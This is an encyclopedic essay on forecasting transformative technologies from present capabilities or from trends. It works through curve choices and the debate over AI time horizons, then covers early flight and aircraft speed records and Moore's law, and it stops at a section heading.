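# Forecasting transformative technologies from present capabilities or from trends

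## What it means to forecast from present capabilities or from trends

Technology forecasting means predicting what machines, materials and techniques will be able to do, when they will appear and how quickly people will adopt them. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) traces its modern form to 1945, when a committee under the engineer Theodore von Kármán surveyed the inventions of the Second World War for the US Army Air Forces and considered what research should follow. Private firms took up the practice in the 1960s and 1970s. The stakes are highest for transformative technologies, which change how a large part of society works, as the aeroplane and the computer did.

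A *present-capability forecast* is based on what a technology can do now and the obstacles visible now. *Trend extrapolation* extends a measured past rate of change into the future. The lecture notes *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting* make a similar distinction using terms from calculus. A zeroth-order forecast assumes that the world stays roughly constant, and a first-order forecast assumes that it keeps changing at its recent rate. The gap between the two forecasts depends on the *forecast horizon*, or how far ahead they look. The National Research Council classifies horizons under five years as short, five to ten years as medium, and anything beyond that as long.

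### Arguments from the present

The simplest forecast from present capabilities is the *no-change forecast*, which is that a quantity will stay at its latest value. For some quantities, this is hard to beat. Duke University's teaching notes, *Simple forecasting models*, examine the daily exchange rate between the dollar and the euro from 1999 to 2014. The average daily change was about a tenth of its standard error, so the data gave no reason to expect a move in either direction. The notes also warn that purely random steps, simulated on a spreadsheet, often produce what looks like a strong trend. No-change forecasts can do well outside finance too. The United States deported 332,227 people in 2016 and 337,287 in 2018, so using the 2016 figure as a forecast for 2018 would have missed by less than 2%.

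More often, people who reason from the present point to something the technology cannot do. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is a clear specimen (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work). The post cites the weak results of leading AI models on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that people find easy, and everyday blunders such as not seeing that an event in 2025 cannot have caused one in 2024. An argument of this shape needs two premises. One is that the ability is missing, which anyone can check. The other is that it will stay missing for the whole forecast horizon, and no inspection of today's system can establish that. (The post also calls progress slow and incremental, which is a claim about a trend. Real forecasts mix the two approaches all the time.)

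Reasoning from present capabilities is on firmer ground when it relies on known physical limits, because better engineering does not remove them. But forecasters can rarely tell from a limit when it will be reached. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert used the Earth's finite supply of oil, together with the growth of production, to predict a US peak around 1970 and a world peak between 1985 and 2000. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) collected the many later predictions of an imminent world peak and found that they had failed fairly consistently, while production kept rising. The forecasters were right that oil is finite, but they had little way of telling how far off the limit was.

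### One measure, five forecasts

Trend extrapolation needs a *performance measure*, a number one can track over time, such as the cost of sequencing a genome or the top speed of an aircraft. Suppose such a measure was 5 a year ago and is 10 today, and that something important happens when it reaches 1,000.

A linear forecast adds the same amount every year. An exponential forecast multiplies by the same ratio. UMBC's *Naive Forecasts*, an economics exercise from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, writes the two rules as

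- same change: X(t) = 2X(t−1) − X(t−2)
- same ratio: X(t) = X(t−1) × X(t−1)/X(t−2)

With these numbers, the linear rule gives (1,000 − 10)/5 = 198 years to reach the threshold, and the exponential rule gives log₂(1,000/10), or about 6.6 years. An *S-curve* looks exponential at first and then flattens towards a ceiling, so the forecast depends on the ceiling the forecaster assumes. The table uses the standard (logistic) S-curve, drawn through the same two points.

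| Forecast | Next year | In five years | Reaches 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 10 | never |
| Linear | 15 | 35 | in 198 years |
| Exponential | 20 | 320 | in 6.6 years |
| S-curve, ceiling 1,100 | 19.9 | 254 | in 10 years |
| S-curve, ceiling 900 | 19.9 | 243 | never |

A forecaster who decides to follow the trend must therefore still choose which curve to fit. For someone planning twenty years ahead, the linear forecast is practically the same as no change, and both are far from the exponential forecast. An error in the growth rate matters less than the choice of curve. If the measure doubles every eighteen months instead of every twelve, the date in the exponential forecast moves from 6.6 years away to about 10. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a review of the field, also say that success depends on picking a suitable curve.

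Armstrong (2001), in *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data*, holds that multiplicative growth usually describes economic behaviour better than additive growth. When the causes are unclear, however, he advises caution, either by switching to an additive trend or by *damping*, which means shrinking the assumed growth as the horizon lengthens. He illustrates the risk with Mark Twain's calculation that the Lower Mississippi, which had shortened by 242 miles in 176 years, would be a mile and three-quarters long in another 742 years. A test on 1,001 economic and business series found that damping improved accuracy substantially, most of all at long horizons. But assuming slow growth is the careful choice only where overestimating is the worse mistake, which may not be the case if the trend leads to something dangerous.

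Two data points are also very few. Armstrong considers fewer than five risky, and one reason is that a single yearly change doesn't show how much yearly changes vary. With a longer record, a forecaster can estimate two numbers. The *drift* is the average yearly change in the logarithm of the quantity, and the *volatility* is the typical size of the yearly departures from that average. If the measure had run 5, 10, 16, 40, the yearly changes in its natural logarithm would be 0.69, 0.47 and 0.92, which gives a drift of 0.69 (a doubling per year, on average) and a volatility of about 0.22. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that the inflation-adjusted price of coal has had a drift close to zero for 150 years, while solar modules have become about 10% cheaper per year since 1980. Extrapolating the trend for coal therefore gives nearly the same forecast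 as assuming no change.

All of this assumes that the drift itself holds still. A *trend break* is a lasting change in the rate of improvement, and the National Research Council warns that extrapolation gets harder when the forces behind a trend change substantially. *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting* contains a possible case in a footnote. The computing power that went into the largest AI experiments grew about tenfold a year from 2012 to 2018, but a later comparison of two successive record-holders suggested something nearer to a doubling. (Two record-holders make a thin basis for a rate, for the reason just given.)

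### Why an S-curve hides inside an exponential

In the table, the S-curve that never reaches 1,000 is at 19.9 after one year, and the exponential that reaches it in under seven years is at 20. The values are 39 and 40 after two years, and 75 and 80 after three. A measurement error of a few per cent would hide the difference for most of those three years.

The reason is in the equation. A logistic curve follows

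y′ = k(1 − y/L)y,

where y is the quantity, y′ its rate of growth, k the initial growth rate and L the ceiling. While y is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation is practically y′ = ky, which is exponential growth. Early data therefore say a lot about k and next to nothing about L. Sandberg and colleagues show that it can be worse than this. Real processes need not slow down in the gradual way the logistic formula assumes. If the brake stays off entirely until the quantity reaches half its ceiling, then even infinitely many perfect measurements from before that point are compatible with any higher ceiling.

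Fitting an S-curve anyway will produce a ceiling and a date for the bend, but these tend to be artefacts. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and refitted a logistic curve as the cases came in. The estimated date of the bend moved later with each forecast until the real bend arrived. They advise treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think the slowdown sets in early, and looking for outside knowledge of what limits the growth.

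AI progress is a current example. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, and has reported that this length is growing exponentially. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and estimated that the curve's inflection point was in June 2025. That is close to the end of the data, where Sandberg and colleagues would expect a fit to place it whether or not growth was slowing. Ge and colleagues also built a more complex model, in which capability is the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for trained reasoning. Its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026.

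*Empiricists vs Extrapolators*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released models that fell on the exponential trend the day the preprint came out, and treats the preprint as debunked. New models well above the plain S-curve would count against that curve, but hardly against the two-part model, which at that date still predicted nearly the same values as the exponential.

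### Measures and milestones

A *milestone* is a yes-or-no event, such as the first powered flight, and it may or may not follow from a performance measure. The worked example relied on the unstated assumption that it does, since "something important" happened at 1,000.

That link can fail in several ways. The scale may be uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that for AI systems the step from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Ratios on the scale may also be meaningless. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, illustrates this with temperature. 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is arbitrary. If a benchmark score also has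 an arbitrary zero, "exponential progress" on it depends partly on the choice of axis.

Forecasters can also choose the right measure, and even predict it correctly, without foreseeing what it will lead to. The National Research Council reports that early forecasters of the personal computer and the mobile phone failed to imagine what falling prices would do in combination with network effects (a phone is more useful when more people have one).

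The opposite problem is that a milestone may have no trend leading up to it. Before the first aeroplane flew, there was no series of aeroplane speeds to extend. In other cases a trend exists, but in a different series from the one people are watching. *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting* gives the example of hospitals in February 2020. The number of free intensive-care beds was steady, so extrapolating it would have given no warning. Forecasters needed to extrapolate the number of Covid cases instead. Choosing the right series requires some idea of what causes what, which curve-fitting does not provide.

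### What "more accurate" can mean

If the measure that went from 5 to 10 actually grows by 80% a year from now on, it will reach 189 in five years. The exponential forecast of 320 is then 131 too high and the linear forecast of 35 is 154 too low, so their absolute errors are similar. As a ratio, however, the exponential forecast is off by a factor of 1.7 and the linear forecast by 5.4. The exponential forecast also predicts that the measure will reach 1,000 about a year too early, and the linear forecast some 190 years too late. If the measure instead levels off at 50, the linear forecast is the closest for year five, but it wrongly predicts that the measure will eventually reach 1,000. The no-change forecast is off by 40 in year five but correctly predicts that the measure will never reach 1,000.

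The way curves are scored can decide which one appears better. Ge and colleagues report an average squared error of 27 for their S-curve, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they calculated the errors on raw task lengths, so the few latest and largest values dominate the average, whereas METR fitted its line to the logarithms of task lengths. Ge and colleagues call the comparison unfair. They also scored every curve on the data used to fit it, and a good fit to past data is only weak evidence that a curve will predict well.

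A *hindcast* is a better test. It makes a forecast using only the data available at a past date and compares it with what followed. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) typically takes six years of observations, forecasts every later year on record, then moves the window forward and repeats. Later information can still enter a hindcast. The paper tests curves that relate cost to the total quantity produced, and it assumes that future production is known, which no forecaster at the time could have known.

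Farmer and Lafond argue that a single-number forecast can be dangerous when uncertainty is large and people take the forecast too seriously. A forecaster can give ranges instead. These are well calibrated if they contain the outcome as often as the forecaster said they would, so about eight in ten outcomes should fall inside the 80% ranges. Ranges should also widen as forecasts extend further into the future. If yearly surprises are independent, the typical error grows with the square root of the horizon, which is the basis of a formal error model for technology costs. Checking calibration requires many forecasts with known results, so *superforecasters*, people selected for a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, have provided little direct evidence about forecasting thirty years ahead.

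The National Research Council instead prefers to judge a forecast by whether it led to better decisions. That is a reasonable aim, though the Council concedes that nobody can tell without hindsight whether a decision was good.

### The forecasts people remember

Arguments about forecasting rely on anecdotes, but the same anecdote can support opposite conclusions. PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data* describes a September 2025 post by Julian Schrittwieser of Anthropic, who compared talk of an AI slowdown to early 2020, when commentators ignored the obvious exponential growth of Covid cases. His recollection is fair, but the epidemic also shows the risk of extending a trend too far. Cases were then doubling perhaps every four and a half days, and at that rate the whole world would have been infected within four months.

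Selection bias affects which forecasts and which technologies people remember. If a hundred experts each declare some device impossible and ninety are right, the ten who were wrong are the ones quoted later, because people rarely collect remarks about machines that never worked. Aviation, computing and genome sequencing are famous because they improved so much, so a sample of such successes makes trend extrapolation look more reliable than it is, just as a sample of abandoned projects would do for scepticism.

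Published research is not entirely free of this bias, since much of it is never scored for accuracy. When Tsai and colleagues screened the literature on trend extrapolation from 1990 to 2022, they examined 327 papers in full and kept 25. The rest failed at least one of their conditions, which included a clear account of the data and a test on observations held back from the fitting. The best protection is to fix the list of technologies and the forecasting rule before looking at any outcome, and then to hindcast every series on the list. Some bias probably remains even then, because people mostly keep long price records for products that continued to sell.

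## Forecasts of powered flight and of aircraft speed

The first aeroplane flight is probably the most repeated anecdote about technology forecasting, and it now appears in arguments about AI. On 17 December 1903, the brothers Orville and Wilbur Wright, bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio, flew a motor-driven machine four times near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. The longest flight lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet. Eight weeks earlier, Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known astronomers in the United States, had published an article explaining why such machines were unlikely to succeed. The later history of aircraft speed is less famous and has nearly the opposite moral, since speed grew roughly exponentially for sixty years and then stopped increasing.

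### Newcomb's argument

Newcomb based his technical case in *Is the Airship Coming?* (McClure's Magazine, September 1901) on size. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so each square foot of wing must hold up twice the weight. The smallest machine therefore has the best chance. Newcomb concluded that "the first successful flyer will be the handiwork of a watchmaker" and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought that lifting a man would require a new metal, so light and rigid that a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton.

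The geometry is right, and people who believed in flight accepted it. The Wrights recalled in their 1908 article for The Century that as boys they had built larger and larger copies of a toy helicopter, and that the larger ones flew worse. But the argument leaves out speed. The lift on a wing is proportional to its area times the square of its speed, so a machine of twice the size can carry its doubled load per square foot by flying √2 times as fast, or 41% faster. That takes roughly 41% more engine power per pound of aircraft, which was a real burden but hardly a prohibitive one when engines were becoming several times lighter. Newcomb knew the relation, and explained in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields of Popular Science* (1906) that a tilted plane will bear any required weight if it moves fast enough.

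Newcomb also objected that landing was an unsolved problem. In The Independent of 22 October 1903, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024), he pointed out that only speed keeps an aeroplane up, so a pilot who slowed down to land would start to drop. He doubted that any inventor had put a workable answer on paper. He was forecasting from present capabilities, but his knowledge of them was out of date, since people were by then landing gliders routinely. The American engineer Chanute (1904), who surveyed the field that winter, reported that the German engineer Otto Lilienthal had made over 2,000 gliding flights before a gust killed him in 1896, and that Chanute's own team had made several thousand more without an accident. Newcomb's remark about the watchmaker was also out of date. In 1896 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had flown steam-driven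 models three times over about three-quarters of a mile, and each time the model landed fit to fly again.

Newcomb limited his claim to existing means. In the 1906 book he considered it as good as demonstrated that "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force" could not produce a practicable machine for long flights. He left room for discoveries such as a material a hundred times as strong as steel, or a way of reversing gravity. In 1903 he had called it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would find forces to carry people between continents faster than a bird. In 1906 he called this only "not impossible", although the Wrights had flown 24 miles in the meantime. The 1903 wording is in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Simon Newcomb*, whose editor could find no source for the line most often quoted against him.

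Newcomb also considered the optimists' argument that a century which had produced so many wonders would surely be followed by one that produced the airship. He replied that nobody had been looking for those wonders. A person in 1800 would have imagined flying machines but not the telephone, whereas some long-studied problems, such as squaring the circle, had turned out to be impossible. This is a fair reply to a vague faith in progress, but not to a measured trend in something that flight depends on, which Newcomb did not discuss.

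### Other sceptics, including Wilbur Wright

George Melville, engineer-in-chief of the US Navy, wrote in 1901 that in commercial flight man was "no nearer fulfillment than he was ages ago when he first dreamed of flying" (quoted in Futility Closet's *unquote 405*, 2012). He was making a claim about the trend, which he took to be flat. George Sutherland's *Twentieth Century Inventions: A Forecast* (1901), excerpted in *visions of air-ships hovering over a doomed city* (2011), dismissed air transport because lifting goods takes far more power than moving them along the ground. Sutherland was right about the power, and most heavy freight still travels by land and sea.

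On 9 October 1903, two days after Langley's full-sized machine fell into the Potomac, the New York Times published the editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*. It supposed that evolution might need a thousand years to produce a flier from a bird with rudimentary wings, and ten thousand from a bird with none, so mathematicians and mechanics might need "from one million to ten million years" to build a flying machine (quoted in the Experimental Aircraft Association's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule*). The Wrights flew 69 days later. The full text plainly mocks Langley, and the arithmetic is part of the joke, though people often cite the editorial as the worst forecast ever made.

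Wilbur Wright knew more than any of the sceptics, yet he later said that in 1901, two years before the brothers flew, he had told Orville that man would not fly for fifty years. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* prints the remark without a source. People usually trace it to a speech he gave in Paris in November 1908, which would make it a recollection from seven years later. But it fits the brothers' account in The Century, where they called the experiments of 1901 "far from encouraging". Their glider had produced much less lift than the published tables of air pressure implied, so they stopped relying on other people's figures, built two testing machines, and measured nearly fifty wing shapes at angles from 0 to 45 degrees.

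If Wilbur remembered correctly, his forecast was off by a factor of about 25. The obstacle he saw was real, but much of it was bad data, and better measurements removed it. He could not have predicted that from any trend in the published tables.

### What a trend forecaster could have used

Engine weight was the best series available. Most of the figures below come from Chanute's *Progress in Flying Machines* (1894) and his later survey.

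| Year | Engine | Pounds per horsepower |
|---|---|---|
| 1852 | Giffard's steam engine, for a balloon | 154 |
| 1885 | Renard and Krebs's electric motor, for a balloon | 130 |
| 1890 | Lightest steam engines in use | 60 |
| 1894 | Maxim's steam engine | 8 |
| 1897 | Ader's steam engine | 7 |
| 1903 | The Wrights' petrol engine | about 15 |

Chanute also estimated how light an engine needed to be. Experiments suggested that an aeroplane could support about 100 pounds per horsepower. He guessed that the motor and its fuel could make up half of this, or 50 pounds per horsepower, in level flight. Because climbing needs more power and his estimates were rough, he saw a possibility of success at 10 or 15 pounds. Hiram Maxim, an American-born inventor working in England, had already achieved a lower weight per horsepower than that. A forecaster who measured progress by engine weight and assumed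 that a light enough engine would make flight possible would therefore have expected aeroplanes in the mid-1890s.

Maxim and the French inventor Clément Ader more or less bet that a light enough engine would make flight possible. Each built a full-sized machine for about $100,000. Maxim's weighed 8,000 pounds and lifted itself off its track at 36 miles per hour in 1894, but neither machine was stable enough to fly properly. The engine trend was real, and the estimate of how light an engine had to be was about right, but stability was still a problem. The Wrights succeeded in 1903 with an engine about twice as heavy for its power as Maxim's.

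Glider distances would have been even less help. *Chanute Experiments* reports that Lilienthal had made glides of up to about 1,200 feet by 1896. The Wrights managed just over 300 feet in 1901 and just over 600 in 1902. Extrapolating from these distances would have suggested that gliding was getting worse, just when the Wrights were learning to control a glider in strong winds.

Langley's models persuaded people, including Langley himself, who wrote in McClure's in 1897 that "the great universal highway overhead" would soon open. He then enlarged the design to carry a man, and the full-size machine crashed on launch on 7 October and 8 December 1903. Chanute suspected the launching gear, but added that a machine scaled up in this way would necessarily be very frail. Newcomb's law of size applied to the machine because Langley had kept the same design when he enlarged it.

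### How the optimists reasoned

Most of the optimists did not extrapolate from trends. Fijnje, a retired Dutch engineer whose book appeared in English in 1894, reviewed the experiments since the first balloons and expected the problem of flight to be solved soon. Others had been encouraged by light engines decades earlier, as in Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?*, but they asked whether an engine was good enough for flight, not how fast engines were improving.

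Chanute did this most carefully, splitting flight into ten problems, including air resistance, the motor, the propeller, materials, balance, steering, take-off and landing, and judging how far experimenters had got with each. He thought the motor and propeller were good enough to make a start, and that balance was now the most important problem because nearly every practical trial had failed for lack of it. He therefore recommended learning to control a glider before adding a motor. He predicted that man would fly, "perhaps at no very distant day", in an aeroplane with fixed, curved wings. The Wrights read the book and followed much the same course.

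This was also a present-capability forecast. Chanute and Newcomb used the same physics and the same law of size, but Chanute kept a current list of obstacles and noticed which had been overcome, while Newcomb treated flight as a single problem that people had always failed to solve. A trend forecaster in 1903 would have been more accurate than Newcomb, but about a decade early. Chanute identified the right bottleneck but gave no date, so his timing can't be judged.

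Chanute's forecasts of how aeroplanes would be used were less accurate. In 1894 he expected them to carry between three and ten passengers, and in 1904 he wrote that they were "not to be thought of as commercial carriers". Orville Wright also expected that the aeroplane would never do much passenger business, according to a newspaper report from about the start of 1909 (Northeastern NC Stories, *Aeroplane's Limitations as Seen by an Expert*, 2020). Chanute's reason was again the law of size. He saw that faster machines would need less wing, but expected only a modest gain. The weight carried on each square foot of wing has risen from about 1.5 pounds for the Wrights' 1903 machine to about 130 pounds for a loaded Boeing 747.

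### The first years of flying

A trend in flight distances began on 17 December 1903, but hardly anyone followed it. *They Wouldn't Believe the Wrights Had Flown* (Kelly, 1955) describes how the brothers flew in 1904 and 1905 over a pasture beside a tram line near Dayton. Passengers who had seen them went to a local newspaper to ask why it printed nothing about the flights. Its former city editor told Kelly, "We just didn't believe it." Kelly thought articles like Newcomb's had helped convince editors that such reports must be false.

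On 5 October 1905 Wilbur Wright flew 24 miles, about 150 times the best distance of 1903. Anyone extending that growth rate would have forecast a non-stop flight around the world by the spring of 1908, but Wilbur's best flight by the end of that year was 77 miles. The growth rate was so high because it was measured from the first day the machine worked at all. *The Limits of Flight* (1908), in The Dominion, reported that Newcomb was still doubtful in the autumn of 1908.

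Some sceptics then doubted that aeroplanes could fly fast. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke quotes a calculation by the astronomer William Pickering. The power an aeroplane needs to overcome drag grows with the cube of its speed, so if 30 horsepower gives 40 miles per hour, 100 miles per hour needs 30 × (100/40)³, or about 470 horsepower. Pickering concluded that aeroplanes could not compete with racing cars or locomotives for speed. In 1913 a French Deperdussin racer flew at 127 miles per hour on 160 horsepower, when by his calculation it would have needed about 950. The cube law holds for a given aeroplane, but builders had changed the design and cut drag roughly sixfold. Newcomb had made a similar mistake when he applied a correct scaling law to a design that builders were free to change.

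### Seventy years of speed records

The table gives the Wrights' average speed in 1905, followed by official world records for aircraft that took off under their own power.

| Year | Aircraft | Miles per hour | Growth per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1905 | Wright Flyer III | 38 | |
| 1913 | Deperdussin racer | 127 | 16% |
| 1923 | Curtiss racer | 267 | 8% |
| 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 | 441 | 5% |
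| 1945 | Gloster Meteor (jet) | 606 | 3% |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 (jet) | 1,132 | 6% |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A (jet) | 2,070 | 7% |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71A (jet) | 2,193 | 0.5% |

Chanute expected aircraft to reach 40 to 60 miles per hour soon after the first motor flights, and "eventually perhaps from 100 to 150". His near-term forecast was good, but the fastest aircraft had exceeded his long-term forecast by 1920 and flew at more than ten times those speeds by the 1960s.

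By 1939 the air speed record looked like the top of an S-curve. It had risen only from 441 to 469 miles per hour in five years because, as engineers knew, propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound. A forecaster who fitted a ceiling somewhat above 500 would have been right about piston-engined aircraft, whose record was still only about 531 in 2017, but would have greatly underestimated jet aircraft, which don't need propellers.

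Experts who studied the jet's main component itself, the gas turbine, did not necessarily make better forecasts. In June 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that a gas turbine would weigh at least 13 pounds per horsepower, compared with 1.1 for existing aircraft engines. The committee judged it impractical for aeroplanes, although a German jet had flown in secret ten months earlier.

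Damien Broderick recounts in *The Spike* (1997) that in 1953 the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted the top speeds of vehicles, and that the extended curve reached orbital speed within about four years. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, which matched the extrapolation. The trend continued only because rockets took over from aeroplanes, and it soon ended. Apollo crews reached nearly 25,000 miles per hour in 1969, and no crew has gone appreciably faster since.

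The trend broke sooner for aeroplanes. Extending the growth rate of 1945–1965 would have given a forecast record of about 17,500 miles per hour by 2000 and more than 80,000 by 2025. The record that the SR-71 set in 1976 still stands, and a forecast in 1965 that the record would stay the same would have been 6% too low.

Heat is one reason aircraft speeds stopped rising. Air brought to rest against an aircraft's nose reaches a temperature of about T(1 + 0.2M²), where T is the outside temperature in kelvins and M is the Mach number, the aircraft's speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. At high altitude, T is about 217 K. The nose temperature is therefore roughly 117°C at Mach 2, which is near the limit for aluminium alloys, and nearly 390°C at Mach 3.2, which is why Lockheed built the SR-71 mostly of titanium. Faster aircraft were possible, and the rocket-powered X-15, dropped from a bomber,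 reached 4,520 miles per hour in 1967. But air forces had less reason to pay for more speed once missiles could shoot down fast bombers and satellites could take reconnaissance photographs.

### Supersonic airliners

Airliner speeds followed a separate trend. The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 190 miles per hour and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 570, an increase of 5% a year. Extended from 1958, this trend reaches 1,350 miles per hour in 1975. Concorde, which cruised at that speed, began passenger service in January 1976. A forecaster would then have had good reason to trust the trend for another twenty years. The trend reaches 17,000 miles per hour by 2026, but airliners still fly at about the speed of the 707.

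The official forecasts were less extreme but still much too high. In the 1960s the US Federal Aviation Administration expected airlines to buy about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. Jets had recently displaced propeller aircraft on long routes, and it seemed natural that passengers would pay for the next increase in speed too. Twenty-six airlines reserved 122 of the supersonic aircraft that Boeing was designing, but Congress ended the project's funding in 1971. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and no airline has flown passengers faster than sound since the last one retired in 2003.

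A forecaster working from present capabilities had good evidence at the time against the forecast of 500 aircraft. In 1964 the government subjected Oklahoma City to 1,253 sonic booms over six months, and by the end about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with them. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, which ruled out many possible routes. Engineers also knew that shock waves add drag. At cruising speed, Concorde got about 7 pounds of lift for each pound of drag, compared with about 17 for a Boeing 747, and it burned roughly as much fuel crossing the Atlantic as a 747 carrying four times as many passengers. The price of oil quadrupled in 1973–74. Nobody could have predicted that from the aircraft's capabilities, but it hurt Concorde most because Concorde used the most fuel per seat.

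Successive increases in speed also saved passengers less time. New York to London is about 3,450 miles. Going from 190 to 570 miles per hour cuts the flying time from 18 hours to 6. Flying at Concorde's speed saves about another three and a half hours, and doubling that speed would save little more than one. Speed could have kept growing exponentially while the benefit to passengers of each further increase shrank towards zero.

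### Clarke's two failures

In *Profiles of the Future*, Clarke divided mistaken forecasts into two kinds. A *failure of nerve* happens when a forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot see that they lead to an inescapable conclusion. A *failure of imagination* happens when a forecaster has the known facts right, but vital facts are still undiscovered and the forecaster does not admit that they might exist. Newcomb is one of Clarke's main examples of a failure of nerve.

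The label fits Newcomb's claims about landing and the size of the first flyer, which published results already contradicted. It fits less well on the main question, because flight cannot have been an inescapable conclusion in 1901 if Wilbur Wright, with better data than Newcomb, really thought it was fifty years off. The Wright brothers had not yet made their corrected measurements. Newcomb also did not lack imagination in Clarke's sense, since he explicitly allowed for unknown forces and even control of gravity. He expected flight to depend on an enormous discovery, but the missing pieces were a better table of air pressures and a way of twisting the wings.

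Failure of imagination better describes the 1939 speed ceiling, at least for anyone who mistook the propeller's limits for the limits of flight. The Academy's committee is harder to classify, because the decisive fact was a military secret in another country.

Both of Clarke's categories explain forecasts that were too low. Such forecasts were a natural worry in 1962, when the speed record had more than doubled in seventeen years. But the forecast of 500 supersonic airliners fits neither category, and a planner who had learned from Clarke to fear only those two mistakes would have been inclined to believe it. The planners of the 1960s had the facts about noise, drag and fuel, much as Newcomb could have had the facts about gliders, but they did not conclude from them that fewer aircraft, or none, should be built.

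## Forecasts of computing power and of game-playing computers

Gordon Moore's forecast of the number of components on a computer chip is the best-known success of trend extrapolation. That number has been rising for longer than the aircraft speed record did, which stopped rising after about sixty years. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a group of transistors and other electronic components made together on one piece of silicon. Moore published his forecast in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), when he directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, which had been making chips for only about four years.

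### Moore's five data points

The Computer History Museum's *1965* reports that Moore drew his trend line through only five points. In *Moore's Law at 40* (2006), he recalled that the first was a single transistor from 1959 and the last was a chip of about 60 components that Fairchild had not yet put on sale. Growth from 1 component to about 64 in six years is a doubling every year. *Electronics* magazine had asked for a ten-year forecast, so Moore extended the line to 64 × 2¹⁰, or about 65,000 components, in 1975.

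Moore was forecasting the number of components on the most economical chip, not on the largest chip that could be made. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the package over more of them, but it also makes a ruinous defect more likely. Suppose a chip costs C to make and a fraction e^(−n/N) of chips with n components work. Each working component then costs C·e^(n/N)/n, which is lowest when n = N. N rises when manufacturers reduce defects or shrink the components, so the most economical chip then has more components. In 1965, Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per chip. He expected that number to reach 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much.

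He also looked for obstacles. Engineers already worked precisely enough to fit 65,000 components into a quarter of a square inch. He saw no fundamental barrier to making nearly every component work, and he argued that a flat chip has enough surface to shed its heat. He thus combined a trend extrapolation with a check on present capabilities, rather like Chanute's list of problems for flight.

Sceptics also argued from present capabilities. Only 10 to 20% of individual transistors worked, so they put the chance of getting eight good ones on a chip at 0.2⁸, or less than three in a million. But this calculation assumes that transistors fail independently. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* explains that a single flaw in the silicon often ruins several neighbouring transistors, so chips with eight transistors worked about as often as single transistors did.

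Moore misjudged other people's forecasts. At an industry panel in 1964, Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments predicted that in about ten years firms would be making 750 million logic gates (small circuits of a few transistors) a year. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predicted 250,000 gates on one wafer, the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut chips. Moore thought Haggerty's forecast was perceptive and Knowles's was ridiculous, because his laboratory was struggling to make a handful. The industry achieved what Knowles predicted, and Haggerty's figure was far too low.

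By 1975 the most complex chip on Moore's graph was a memory with about 32,000 components, so Moore's forecast was too high by a factor of two. A no-change forecast of 64 would have been too low by a factor of 500. A linear forecast that added 32 components a year, the latest annual gain, would have given 384, too low by a factor of 83.

The forecast's apparent accuracy depends partly on the chip used to judge it. Hutcheson, in *Moore's Law*, counts the components differently and concludes that the forecast of 65,000 components technically came true, but leading microprocessors of the time had only about 5,000 transistors.

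### How Moore predicted a slowdown

Moore revised his forecast in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975) by splitting the trend into its causes. Yearly doubling since 1959 amounted to a 65,000-fold increase. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness", mostly in using space that earlier designs had wasted. Intel's new memory was a charge-coupled device (CCD), which packs its parts edge to edge, so there was almost no space left to save. Moore expected only another factor of four from cleverness, and he expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years.

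This argument about an obstacle made it possible to predict a change in the trend that nobody could have found by fitting a curve to the total. If the number of components per chip had doubled every year from 1975, it would have reached 34 billion by 1995. Doubling every two years gives 33 million, which is much closer to the roughly 67 million transistors on the largest memory chips of 1995.

Moore predicted the slowdown too late, though. He knew that Intel was developing larger CCD memories, so he delayed the slowdown in his forecast by about five years. Those memories never went on sale, because stray particles from the packaging erased their data, and the slowdown began immediately. "I knew too much," he wrote in 2006. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), he concluded that he should have trusted his calculation over his knowledge of unreleased products.

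### Why smaller transistors were cheaper and faster

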